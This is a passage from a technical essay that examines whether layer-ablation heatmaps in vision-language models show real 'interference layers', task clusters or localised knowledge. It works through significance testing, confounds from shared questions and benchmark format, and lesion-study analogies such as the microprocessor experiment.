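Some overlap is likely. When a model gives two options nearly equal probability, almost any disturbance can change its choice, so the same borderline questions will flip at many layers. If every layer flipped the same answers in the same direction, the probability for all 32 layers would be the same as for one, 2.8% at the lowest flip rate. Overlap does not change the expected number of cells showing a gain of two or more questions, which is about 27 of the 960 at a 2% flip rate and about 94 at 5%. But it concentrates these cells in fewer rows, so a row with several red cells may only mean that the unmodified model was unlucky on a few borderline questions.

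Layers may also help the model, in which case switching one off will flip more answers to wrong than to right. If the ratio is two to one, the probability of at least one apparent gain among 32 independent layers is still 32% at a 2% flip rate and 88% at 10%. At the 10% rate, switching off any layer lowers the model's score by an average of 3.3 points, yet most subjects would still have a layer whose removal seems to help.

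The best cell also exaggerates the size of the effect. If 5% of answers flip, equally often in each direction, the best of 32 independent layers gains an average of 2.6 questions, or 8.6 points, even though no layer has a real effect.

### The share of tasks with a gain

LLaVA-Next gained more than 5% on 54.1% of MMMU tasks, which matches 20 out of 37. The vLLM report has 37 rows, covering 30 subjects, six disciplines and the total. Liu and colleagues' other tables list disciplines such as "health and medicine" as tasks, so they may well have counted all 37 rows. The match is less exact for Qwen2-VL, because they report 75.6% and 28 out of 37 is 75.7%. The difference could come from a rounding error or a different set of rows.

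At a 2% flip rate, chance would produce gains in about 18 of the 37 rows, compared with the 20 reported. Almost all of these would be among the 30 subjects, because the disciplines and the total have at least 120 questions each. For Qwen2-VL, which has 28 layers, a 5% flip rate would produce gains in about 28 rows. We chose these flip rates and assumed that the layers are independent, so the matches do not prove that the gains are due to chance. Still, neither reported percentage is evidence of interference until someone measures the flip rate.

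The case is weaker still if the 5% is a relative change, which is one possible reading of "percentage change" in the caption of Liu and colleagues' main heatmap. One more correct answer would then be enough on any subject where the model scores below two-thirds. At a 2% flip rate, each layer has a 20% chance of producing one more correct answer, so nearly every subject would pass the threshold if the layers were independent. The reported 54.1% would be lower than this simple model predicts, perhaps because the layers overlap or because most flips produce wrong answers.

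### Reported gains as numbers of questions

TaLo's held-out results are better evidence than the heatmaps, but many of the largest gains come from only a few more correct answers. The table gives the smallest counts that fit the percentages published in the main results and the appendix.

| Model and task | Reported gain (points) | Correct answers before and after | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
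| Qwen2-VL-2B, maps | 16.6 | 12 and 19 of 42 | 0.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, solutions (chemistry) | 15.6 | 9 and 16 of 45 | 0.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, force and motion | 17.6 | 6 and 9 of 17 | 12.5% |
| LLaVA-Next, geography of the Americas | 20.0 | 2 and 6 of 20 | 6.3% |
| LLaVA-Next, physical geography | 10.4 | 9 and 12 of 29 | 12.5% |
| LLaVA-Next, instance reasoning | 4.2 | 130 and 140 of 240 | 0.1% |
| InternVL2-26B, persuasive strategies | 8.3 | 6 and 7 of 12 | 50% |

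The last column comes from McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists as the paired test for right-or-wrong outcomes. The test counts only the answers that flipped and treats each flip as a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that such tosses would favour the altered model at least as strongly as the real flips did. For a given net gain, it is lowest when no answer flipped from right to wrong. If seven answers flipped to right and none to wrong, the p-value is 1 in 128, or 0.8%.

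The true p-values are probably higher. If Qwen2-VL gained twelve answers on the maps questions and lost five, the net gain would still be seven, but the p-value would be 7.2%. The gain on maps is also the largest of 60 results in the main table for LLaVA-Next and Qwen2-VL, and a 1-in-128 event among that many results is not surprising.

Instance reasoning is the strongest result in the table, although its gain in points is the smallest. Its p-value also depends on how many answers flipped. If 11 flipped to right and one to wrong, it is 0.3%; if 17 flipped to right and seven to wrong, it is 3.2%. Both pairs of counts fit the published accuracies, so Liu and colleagues could settle the p-value by publishing the actual counts.

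Qwen2-VL's maps results also vary between settings. The scores Liu and colleagues report imply that the unmodified model answered 12 of 42 questions correctly (28.6%) in the settings with 10 or 15 probe questions, but 7 (16.7%) in the setting with 20. They acknowledge that base accuracy can vary on small tasks and ask readers to focus on the improvement. If the 42 questions differed each time, the change in base accuracy does not bias the comparison within each setting. But if the questions were the same and the model's answers varied from run to run, that variation could account for part of the seven-question gain.

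### Tasks on which the model scores below chance

A model that scores below the guessing level will tend to improve if anything makes its answers more random. Let A be its accuracy and g the guessing level, and suppose that an intervention replaces the answers to a share s of the questions with random choices. The expected change in accuracy is

(1 − s)A + sg − A = s(g − A),

which is positive whenever A is below g. The intervention needs no connection to the task and could be at any layer.

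LLaVA-Next's gains on maps may be due to chance. The unmodified model got 6 or 7 of the 42 questions right, depending on the setting. With TaLo it got 7, 10 and 11. If every question has four options, random guessing would get 10.5 right on average, so even the best of these results is about as good as guessing.

In that case, Qwen2-VL's 19 correct answers would be well above chance. But the number of options varies in ScienceQA, from two to five in *BToks ScienceQA*, a partial copy of the dataset on Hugging Face. If guessing scores 46.1% on these 42 questions, as it does on ScienceQA's social science questions overall, it would also get about 19 right. Qwen2-VL's largest gain in the main comparison could therefore be a real improvement or a move from below chance to chance. Counting the options in the 42 questions would show which is more plausible.

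Liu and colleagues chose tasks on which the models did poorly, which adds another bias. Some tasks have low scores because the model is weak at them, and others partly because it happened to get borderline questions wrong. Almost any disturbance to the model should bring scores in the second group back up.

### Evidence that the gains are not all luck

Testing on held-out questions removes the largest bias in the heatmaps. A layer with no real effect may do well on the probe questions by luck, but its average gain on new questions should be zero. LLaVA-Next still gained on all ten tasks in the main comparison with 10 probe questions. If gains and losses were equally likely, the probability of ten gains out of ten would be 1 in 1,024.

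Across all three probe sizes, LLaVA-Next's 30 results include 27 gains and two losses, while Qwen2-VL's include 12 gains and 13 losses. InternVL2-26B had nine gains and two losses in 16 results. Chance that is equally likely to raise or lower a score could explain Qwen2-VL's nearly even split, but it is a poor explanation for LLaVA-Next's results on these tasks.

The three probe sizes don't provide three independent tests, because their held-out sets must be almost the same. MMStar has 250 questions for each capability, and the held-out sets contain 240, 235 and 230 of them. On instance reasoning, LLaVA-Next's accuracies match a gain of exactly ten correct answers on each set.

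The choice of tasks could also explain some of LLaVA-Next's consistency. Liu and colleagues say that TaLo does not apply to tasks whose heatmap rows are mostly blue, and they made the heatmaps from the full benchmarks. If they used the maps to decide which tasks to include, they favoured tasks where some layer had already done well on nearly the same questions they later used for testing. Holding out questions within a task does not correct for this. Across all six MMStar capabilities, where no such choice was possible, the changes add up to four more correct answers out of 1,260.

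The probe sets are also too small to reliably identify a layer whose removal helps. If removing any one of 32 layers flips 2% of answers but produces no real gain, and the layers are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one removal improves accuracy on ten questions, so TaLo would nearly always find a layer to switch off. A removal that flips 7% of answers to right and 3% to wrong, a real gain of 4 points, would improve accuracy on only 42% of ten-question sets.

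That makes the clustering in Liu and colleagues' 50 repeated selections surprising. TaLo's tie-breaking rule may have made the choices more consistent, but it would favour late layers on both tasks, whereas the two clusters were in different places.

However, the shared pool of questions could explain the clustering. In a pool of 250 questions, luck alone would make the best of 32 independent layers gain about 2.9 points at a 5% flip rate and 4.1 points at 10%. That layer would then keep coming out ahead in samples from the same pool. LLaVA-Next's actual gains were about 3 points on mathematics and 4 on instance reasoning. A better check would be to split the pool in half and test whether the same layer gains the most in both halves.

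Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gains Naim and colleagues found with TALE in text-only models. They used at least 500 questions to choose layers. With 500 questions and a 10% flip rate, the best of 32 ineffective layers would seem to gain about 3 points, and that gain should disappear on new questions. Llama-3.1-8B gained 20 points on separate arithmetic problems, but that does not show that the smaller gains in VLMs are real.

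### Testing a heatmap properly

The simplest improvement would be to publish how many answers in each cell flipped from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, so that anyone could run McNemar's test. The significance threshold also has to allow for the number of layers. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% by the number of tests, so each of 32 layers would need a p-value below 0.16%. On a 30-question subject, the smallest gain that could meet this threshold is 33 points, with ten answers flipped to right and none to wrong. The correction often changes conclusions in ordinary model comparisons too. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such tests, reports that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard were not statistically significant after correction.

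Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when layers flip many of the same answers. An alternative uses the saved answers to account for this overlap. For each question, the researcher tosses a coin and, on heads, reverses the sign of that question's change at all 32 layers. The researcher then records the gain of the best layer and repeats the whole process thousands of times. The real best layer passes if its gain exceeds 95% of the recorded gains. Because each question's changes are reversed together, the recorded gains reflect the overlap in the real data.

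A gain could still pass this test if it came from making a below-chance model more random. To rule that out, researchers also need the shuffled-vector control described earlier. They should search 32 such disturbances the same way they search the layers, then compare the best disturbance with the best removal on held-out questions.

Running the unmodified model twice would provide another control. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model. In a heatmap study, any flips between the two runs would come from randomness in how the model generates its answers. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an example from Miller in which this lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. If the model always gives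 the same answer to the same question, repeating questions adds no information, and only new questions help.

The number of questions needed to detect a gain of d with a flip rate of f is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² (f − d²) / d².

Here z₁ depends on how strict the threshold is, and z₂ on how often the test should detect a real gain. The formula gives the following numbers for a gain of 3 points, a 10% flip rate and an 80% chance of detection, using a one-sided test with the Bonferroni correction.

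| Comparison | Number of tests | Questions needed per task |
|---|---|---|
| One layer chosen in advance | 1 | About 680 |
| Every layer on one task | 32 | About 1,600 |
| Every layer on all 30 MMMU subjects | 960 | About 2,500 |

Choosing the layer on separate questions, as TaLo does, reduces the second case to the first if the researchers also choose the task in advance. Even 680 questions is far more than most heatmap rows have. ScienceQA's validation set has 4,241 questions in 127 categories, an average of 33 each. The whole dataset would provide about 167 per category, but Lu and colleagues count only 9,122 different questions among its 21,208 items. Items that share a question are likely to flip together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* has a similar problem with paraphrases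 of the same question, and handles it by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

MMMU's larger test set would have enough questions for broader tasks. According to Yue and colleagues, it has 10,500 questions, about 350 per subject, and three of the six disciplines have more than 1,600 each: technology and engineering (2,784), science (2,426), and health and medicine (1,752). A study could therefore look for a 3-point gain at any of 32 layers in these disciplines, though correcting for testing all three would require somewhat more than 1,600 questions in each. For a single subject such as geography, the study could reliably detect only much larger gains.

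## Comparing tasks by their patterns of sensitivity

Single cells of a heatmap are noisy, but each row has one cell for every layer, and Liu and colleagues also compared whole rows. They reasoned that tasks which need the same abilities should gain or lose from switching off the same layers. Each row is a task-layer interaction vector, and they define the distance between tasks i and j as

d_ij = 1 − ρ_ij,

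where ρ_ij is the Pearson correlation between the two vectors. The distance is 0 if the scores rise and fall together, about 1 if they are unrelated, and 2 if they move in exactly opposite ways.

In the invented heatmap, geography has the vector (−30, −2, −15, +1) and chart reading has (−14, +3, 0, −3). Subtracting each vector's mean gives (−18.5, 9.5, −3.5, 12.5) and (−10.5, 6.5, 3.5, 0.5). The products of matching entries add up to 250, and the squares add up to 601 and 165, so

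ρ = 250 / √(601 × 165) ≈ 0.79 and d ≈ 0.21.

A base accuracy that is high or low by chance shifts a whole row up or down, but this doesn't affect the distance because the calculation subtracts the mean. The distance depends only on the pattern of the losses, not their size.

The two tasks are similar by this measure, yet they have different interference layers. Switching off layer 4 helps geography and hurts chart reading, while switching off layer 2 does the reverse. The correlation is high mainly because switching off layer 1 hurts both tasks most.

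### The seven clusters

Liu and colleagues computed these distances for nearly 100 tasks from six benchmarks, using LLaVA-Next, and sorted the tasks into seven clusters. They plotted the tasks with t-SNE, a method that arranges points on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close. t-SNE can show clusters even in data that has none, so the plot is weak evidence by itself. They conclude that tasks with shared demands have similar sensitivity patterns and share interference layers.

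The table gives some members of each cluster that fit its label and some that do not.

| Label | Members that fit | Members that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | Arithmetic reasoning, maths word problems | Cities, informational texts |
| Analytical reasoning | Visual reasoning, engineering | Image emotion, magnets |
| Scientific knowledge | Chemistry, physics, astronomy | Literature, art and design |
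| Integrative reasoning | Logical reasoning | Pharmacy, design |
| Perceptual categorisation | Coarse perception, celebrity recognition | Solutions (chemistry), states of matter |
| Predictive reasoning | Future prediction | Music, context clues |
| Relational understanding | Physical relation, social relation | State capitals, ancient Mesopotamia |

The full list has 109 entries but only 99 different names, because ten names appear in two clusters each. Each task has one vector, so it should be in only one cluster, but some of the repeated names may refer to different tasks. For example, MMStar and MMMU both have a mathematics task, which would explain why "math" appears under both analytical and predictive reasoning. Pharmacy, which appears under both scientific knowledge and integrative reasoning, is harder to explain because it is an MMMU subject with no obvious counterpart in the other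 benchmarks.

Some tasks would appear to be neighbours by chance. With 99 tasks there are 4,851 pairs, and if all the vectors were unrelated noise over 32 layers, about 120 pairs would still correlate above 0.35. A reader can easily find a plausible label for a few members of a group and overlook the rest, so the labels need a test that does not depend on reading the lists.

Liu and colleagues' own results are also weak evidence against the claim that interference layers carry over between tasks in the same cluster. Coarse and fine-grained perception are in the same cluster, but TaLo chose layer 1 for the first and layer 15 for the second. It also chose layer 1 for logical reasoning, which is in a different cluster. The evidence is weak because choices based on ten questions are unreliable. A direct test would be to choose a layer on one task, switch it off on another, and check whether this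 helps more often within clusters than between them.

### Layers that every task needs

If switching off a layer hurts every task, that layer raises every correlation in the map. In the invented example, the correlation between geography and chart reading falls from 0.79 to −0.18 when layer 1 is left out of the calculation.

The effect can be large in a full-sized model too. Suppose that switching off one of 32 layers costs every task 30 points, and that the other differences between layers are noise with a standard deviation of 4 points. The shared loss then contributes a variance of about 27 and the noise contributes 16, so two tasks with nothing else in common have an expected correlation of

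27 / (27 + 16) ≈ 0.63.

*Hymba* (2024) gives an example of such a layer in a text-only model whose layers combine attention with a second module, called an SSM. The paper removed one attention or SSM module at a time and measured accuracy on 1,000 questions for each of three tasks. Removing an SSM module lowered accuracy by 1.2% on average, but removing the one in the first layer could lower it to the level of guessing.

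A shared loss could also create clusters. It is easier to distinguish from noise in tasks with many questions or a high starting accuracy, so those tasks would correlate most strongly with one another. This may help explain the perceptual cluster, since LLaVA-Next starts at roughly 65 to 72% on coarse perception, attribute recognition, celebrity recognition and text reading, compared with about 30% on MMStar's mathematics questions.

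### Tasks from the same benchmark

The quantitative cluster, which Liu and colleagues cite first, groups tasks by benchmark more than by ability. Eight of its eleven tasks are MathVista categories. The other three are cities, informational texts, and particle motion and energy, which are ScienceQA topics. Both tasks called "math" are in other clusters, as are MMMU's accounting questions, which also require calculation.

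MathVista differs from the other five benchmarks in its format. *MathVista* reports that 44.8% of its questions have no options, so the model must write a number or a list, which Liu and colleagues match to the reference text. A layer that helps the model write a number in the expected form would matter to many MathVista tasks and to almost no tasks in a multiple-choice benchmark. This cannot be the whole explanation, because most of MathVista's geometry questions must have options. Random guessing scores 20.1% on them, compared with 3.8% on the word problems.

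Format also seems to shape clusters of text-only tasks. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, recorded how active each attention head was on 22 tasks, subtracted the average over all tasks, and clustered the resulting profiles. Five groups recurred in nine models. One group combined school science questions, common-sense completion and everyday physical reasoning, which call for different knowledge but all require choosing among options. The clearest division, which appeared in all nine models, separated formal tasks, such as matching brackets, from everything else. These groups are better supported than Liu and colleagues' clusters because they recur across models. However, they are based on activity rather than sensitivity, and a head can be active on a task without affecting the answer.

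### Questions that count towards two tasks

The strongest objection to the quantitative cluster is that many of its tasks share questions. In this invented example, two tasks have two questions each and share question 1. The unmodified model answers all three questions correctly.

| | Layer 1 off | Layer 2 off | Layer 3 off | Layer 4 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 (both tasks) | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
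| Question 2 (task A only) | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Question 3 (task B only) | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Score for task A | 0 | −50 | −50 | −100 |
| Score for task B | 0 | −50 | −100 | −50 |

No two of the questions are correlated, but the two tasks have a correlation of 0.5. More generally, if tasks with n_A and n_B questions share m of them, and all questions flip independently and equally often, the expected correlation is

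ρ = m / √(n_A n_B).

Each MathVista question has one task label and, on average, 1.45 skill labels. All four sources of its geometry problems carry the skill labels "geometry" and "algebraic", and no other source has "geometry" as a main skill. The task "geometry problem solving" and the skill "geometry reasoning" therefore cover nearly the same questions. Geometry makes up 23.3% of MathVista and algebra 28.5%. If every geometry question also counts as algebraic, as the source labels imply, noise alone produces a correlation of √(23.3 / 28.5) ≈ 0.90 between the two skills. The same calculation gives 0.64 for numeric common sense and arithmetic.

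Shared questions also predict which MathVista tasks fall outside the quantitative cluster. Textbook question answering and scientific reasoning are grouped under scientific knowledge, and five of the six textbook sources are labeled "scientific". But shared questions cannot explain why geometry and arithmetic are in the same cluster, since no source has both as main skills. That grouping could come from a shared mathematical ability or from MathVista's format.

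Other benchmarks overlap as well. MMMU's humanities and social science discipline includes the sociology and literature questions, yet all three are listed as tasks under scientific knowledge. Each subject makes up 30 of the discipline's 120 questions, so noise alone would produce a correlation of 0.5 between the subject and the discipline. MMStar's questions came from six benchmarks, including the other five in Liu and colleagues' study. Liu and colleagues also used most of the benchmark versions that *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* examined, so perception tasks from MMStar and MMBench may contain some of the same items. ScienceQA is an exception, because MMStar's creators used its test set and Liu and colleagues used its validation set.

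### Four tasks on the same images

A better way to compare tasks is to keep the images fixed and change only the instruction. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) did this for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 12,000 photographs and four tasks: answering a question, reading marked text, writing a caption, and retrieving the right caption from 50 candidates.

Their method for finding important neurons, which are single units inside the MLPs, is called HONES. It first replaces each attention head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and finds the heads whose replacement hurts the task most. It then ranks neurons by how much less they contribute to the correct answer when those heads are disrupted, and keeps the top 1% for each task. Wang and colleagues grouped these neurons by how many tasks they were important for, then suppressed each group while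 testing the model on photographs they had not used to select the neurons. The table shows the relative performance loss in Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a percentage, with gains as negative numbers.

| Neurons suppressed | Question answering | Text reading | Captioning | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important only for question answering | 14.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Important only for text reading | −3.4 | 9.2 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
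| Important only for captioning | 2.4 | −3.8 | 7.4 | 0.1 |
| Important only for retrieval | 2.0 | −2.7 | −2.9 | 1.8 |
| Important for all four | 4.1 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| A random 1% of all neurons | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 |

The first three rows are good evidence that tasks can depend on different components even when the images are the same. Most of the important neurons were important for only one task, but suppressing some of the smaller shared groups reduced performance more. Suppressing the neurons important for both question answering and retrieval lowered question-answering performance by 26.0%.

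Some of this specialisation may come from the form of the answer. In the examples Wang and colleagues examined, the text-reading neurons favoured words such as "transcribe", and the retrieval neurons favoured "yes" and "match". These neurons may help the model answer in the expected form while doing little of the reading or matching themselves.

A task's pattern of sensitivity can also depend partly on what the images contain. In LLaVA-1.5, suppressing the neurons shared by question answering, text reading and captioning lowered caption quality by 14.3%, but by only 4.4% when Wang and colleagues covered the text in the photographs. Covering the text also increased the loss in caption quality from suppressing neurons shared only by question answering and captioning, from 5.0% to 11.0%. Two of Liu and colleagues' tasks could likewise appear similar because both use images with a lot of text.

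HONES reports that, in both models, the important neurons for question answering, text reading and captioning were concentrated in the deeper layers, but most of them served only one task. The three tasks could therefore have similar rows in a heatmap while relying on different neurons in the same layers.

Related abilities can also rely on different components. *K-MSHC* (2025) repeatedly searched a language model for small sets of attention heads sufficient for a task. A few heads appeared in almost every set for checking arithmetic, but no head was that common in the sets for arithmetic word problems. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes an intermediate case, in which a head that is very important for one task has a similar but weaker role in another.

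### How to test the clusters

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks' predefined categories may influence the patterns. Their saved answers would be enough to measure any such influence without rerunning the models.

The first step is to split each task's questions in half at random and correlate the two halves' vectors. This split-half reliability limits how closely any two tasks can be expected to match. Suppose the layers' true effects on an MMMU subject have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the noise in its 30-question scores has a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The two halves would correlate at only about 0.21, because halving the questions doubles the noise variance. Two subjects with identical true patterns and no questions in common would correlate at about 0.35, and many unrelated pairs would correlate that strongly by chance.

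Researchers should then subtract each layer's average effect over all tasks, as Hu and Ramachandran did with their activity profiles. With 99 tasks, the subtraction introduces an average correlation between tasks of only about −0.01. Some of the shared loss may remain in tasks with high starting accuracy, so fitting and removing a separate multiple of the vector of layer averages for each task would be safer.

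A question that belongs to two tasks should count towards only one. The most informative pairs would then be tasks that test the same ability in different benchmarks, such as mathematics in MMStar and MMMU, because neither shared questions nor a shared benchmark could explain any similarity between them.

To test whether tasks that require the same ability have unusually similar sensitivity patterns, researchers can label each task by ability before looking at the clusters, then compute the average correlation between tasks with the same label. They can then shuffle the labels among tasks from the same benchmark thousands of times, recomputing the average each time. The similarity is unusual if the real average exceeds at least 95% of the shuffled ones. Shuffling labels across all tasks instead would count a shared format as a shared ability.

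Controls like these can almost eliminate an effect. Hu and Ramachandran stored models' weights less precisely and tested whether tasks whose head profiles changed more also lost more accuracy. Over 198 combinations of task and model, the correlation was 0.377, but it fell to 0.05 once they controlled for the model and the type of task.

### The same task in different models

Liu and colleagues report that the vectors for a single task differ markedly between VLMs. They find this unsurprising because models with different designs and training data should specialise in different ways. A layer number from LLaVA-Next's map therefore cannot be applied to Qwen2-VL. However, noise would also make the vectors differ, so the difference between models is informative only if it exceeds the difference between vectors computed from two halves of the questions in one model.

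Other studies suggest that some of the variation is real. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked the components of GPT-2 small by their importance for recalling facts. The top three were the same across three random seeds, and the first layer's MLP ranked first by a wide margin. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most important component was the first layer's attention module. An attention-only map, like Liu and colleagues', would therefore include the most important component in Qwen but not in GPT-2.

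Models from one family may have more similar sensitivity patterns. When Hu and Ramachandran restored the precision of one layer at a time in compressed models, layer 1 recovered the most accuracy in all three sizes of LLaMA-3 they tested, but in the Qwen3 models the best layer to restore varied with size. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the role of induction heads, which continue patterns found earlier in the text, may depend on both the model and the data.

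Models could organise abilities in the same way even if they use different layers for them. For example, mathematics tasks might resemble one another in every model but depend on layer 6 in one and layer 20 in another. To test this, researchers could measure the distance between every pair of tasks in each model and correlate these distances across models, even if the models have different numbers of layers. They would first have to remove questions that tasks share, since these make the same tasks look similar in every model. Liu and colleagues publish clusters only for LLaVA-Next, so their clusters are not yet evidence about how VLMs in general organise abilities.

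## Whether sensitivity shows where knowledge is located

In the invented heatmap, zeroing the attention of layer 3 lowered geography accuracy by 15 points and hardly affected counting or chart reading. It is tempting to conclude that the model keeps its geography knowledge in layer 3. This is a localisation claim, a claim that a capability or piece of knowledge is located in particular layers. The reasoning behind it has five steps:

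1. Disabling layer L lowers accuracy on task T.
2. Task T therefore depends on what layer L computes.
3. What layer L computes is specific to task T.
4. It is stored knowledge, and not just the transport of information or the upkeep of the signal.
5. No other layer also holds that knowledge.

A sensitivity score is evidence for only the first step, and only if it is larger than chance would produce. Any of the other steps can fail even when the score has no noise.

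### A small model whose contents are known

Suppose a four-layer model classifies the outline of a country as Portugal or Spain, and the right answer is always Portugal. The layers add points to the two options, and the model outputs the option with more points.

Layer 1 knows nothing about countries. It only carries the outline from the image tokens to the last position. Layers 2 and 3 hold the same fact, and each adds points to Portugal if the outline has arrived. Layer 4 always adds 3 points to Spain, because Spain was the more common answer in training. The test has ten questions. In eight of them the outline is clear, and layers 2 and 3 add 5 points each. In the other two it is blurred, and they add 1 point each. Portugal's lead is

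lead = r (f₂ + f₃) − 3,

where f₂ and f₃ are the points from layers 2 and 3, and r is 1 if layer 1 is on and 0 if it is off.

| Layers off | Lead, clear outlines | Lead, blurred outlines | Accuracy | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +7 | −1 | 80% | |
| 1 | −3 | −3 | 0% | −80 |
| 2 | +2 | −2 | 80% | 0 |
| 3 | +2 | −2 | 80% | 0 |
| 4 | +10 | +2 | 100% | +20 |
| 2 and 3 | −3 | −3 | 0% | −80 |

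The heatmap row for this task is (−80, 0, 0, +20). The largest effect is at layer 1, which contains no geography, and the effect is zero at layers 2 and 3, which hold the fact. Layer 4 meets the definition of an interference layer, although it would help on questions about Spain.

Removing the duplicate would not solve the problem. Without layer 3, layers 1 and 2 would both score −80, and the map would not show which of them carries the outline and which recognises it.

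### Inputs that later layers never met

Zeroing a layer can lower accuracy even if the layer computed nothing about the question. Suppose a unit in a later MLP outputs max(0, 2 − x), where x is one coordinate of the residual stream. An earlier attention module adds 4 to x on every question, which keeps x between 3 and 5, so the unit outputs 0. Zeroing that module leaves x between −1 and 1, so the unit outputs between 1 and 3 and the model may start to give wrong answers.

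Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call a shift like this pernicious because it activates a pathway that the model does not normally use. A shift is harmless if the later layers do not respond to it. They examined three common kinds of intervention on internal vectors, and all three moved the vectors away from the values the model normally produces.

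Combining coordinates from two normal vectors can easily produce an abnormal one. If the normal vectors for some category fill a disc of radius r, then the vectors at (r, 0) and (0, r), measured from the centre, are both normal. Taking the first coordinate from the first vector and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc.

Zeroing was not one of the three interventions, but there is no reason to expect it to shift activations less, since a trained attention module may never output a vector of zeros. It is less clear how often such shifts mislead, because Grant and colleagues demonstrated the pernicious kind in networks they built for the purpose. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses this gap by using cases where the truth is known to score methods of detecting misleading interventions. It also cites a finding by Vaidyanathan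 and colleagues that the error from interactions between components grows as the substitute activation gets further from the normal one.

This is a reason to replace a layer's output with something more typical than zero, such as its average over many questions. In the example above, the average would keep x in its usual range, so accuracy would not fall. If accuracy falls when a layer's output is replaced with zero but not when it is replaced with its average, the layer probably supplies a constant that later layers rely on. Liu and colleagues' "mean replacement" does not provide this check, because it averages a layer's weights, not its outputs.

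### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists have long asked whether damage to one brain region can show that a function is specific to that region. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, describe the two standard patterns. In a *single dissociation*, damage to region a disrupts function A but not function B. In a *double dissociation*, this holds and damage to region b disrupts B but not A. The textbook example of a double dissociation, used in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, is that damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

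In the invented heatmap, removing layer 3 hurts geography but not counting, which is a single dissociation. This may only mean that geography is easier to disrupt. If the right answer usually leads by 1 point on geography questions and by 5 on counting questions, removing any layer will make most geography answers wrong but leave most counting answers right if it shrinks that lead by 2 points.

A double dissociation rules out this explanation, since geography cannot be both easier and harder to disrupt than counting. The invented heatmap does not show one, because every layer whose removal hurts counting also hurts geography. Wang and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B do include one, but between groups of neurons rather than layers. Suppressing the question-answering neurons mainly hurt question answering, and suppressing the text-reading neurons hurt only text reading.

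But even a double dissociation does not show that each component serves only one task. In this example, two layers contribute to both tasks, and a task succeeds if their contributions to it add up to at least 2.

| | Geography | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| Points from layer 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Points from layer 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total with both layers | 4 (right) | 4 (right) |
| Total without layer 1 | 1 (wrong) | 3 (right) |
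| Total without layer 2 | 3 (right) | 1 (wrong) |

The dissociation is perfect, even though each layer contributes a quarter of the points for the task it appears not to serve. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial older literature in which networks without separate modules produced double dissociations. A double dissociation could also appear in a heatmap by chance, since 30 tasks and 32 layers give 435 pairs of tasks and 496 pairs of layers, or 215,760 combinations.

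### The microprocessor with a "Donkey Kong transistor"

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the chip family used in the Atari video game system, and treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours. They then disabled the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

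Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. Some were necessary for only one game, so a researcher might mistake one of them for a transistor dedicated to Donkey Kong.

Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and one game happens to need an operation that the others do not. A fourth game might need it too. A task in a VLM benchmark, like a game, draws on many operations at once. If only the geography questions in a test require the model to compare two regions of an image, the layer that makes the comparison will look like a geography layer.

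They suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as the same sum at every step. For VLMs, this favours testing with images that differ in only one respect, rather than with broad subjects like those in MMMU.

Later authors have disputed what this implies for the study of brains. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* attributes much of the problem to disabling one element at a time. Damage at one site can change activity at distant sites, so the elements are not independent, and even an exhaustive series of single lesions may not reveal what each contributes. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* argues that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's. If it does not, the chip may be a poor model for it.

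VLMs fall somewhere in between, because their designers chose the division into layers but training determined what the layers do. Nothing in training requires a layer to have a single function. A transistor is also a far smaller part of a chip than a layer is of a VLM. Jonas and Kording accept that damage to a larger unit, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, but would not count this as understanding how the system works.

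### Does the layer store knowledge or carry it?

Even if geography depends on layer 3 and counting does not, the layer might only deliver information that the model stores elsewhere. This possibility is especially serious for Liu and colleagues' maps, because the researchers disabled attention and left the MLP weights alone, while the best-known work on where language models store facts points to the MLPs.

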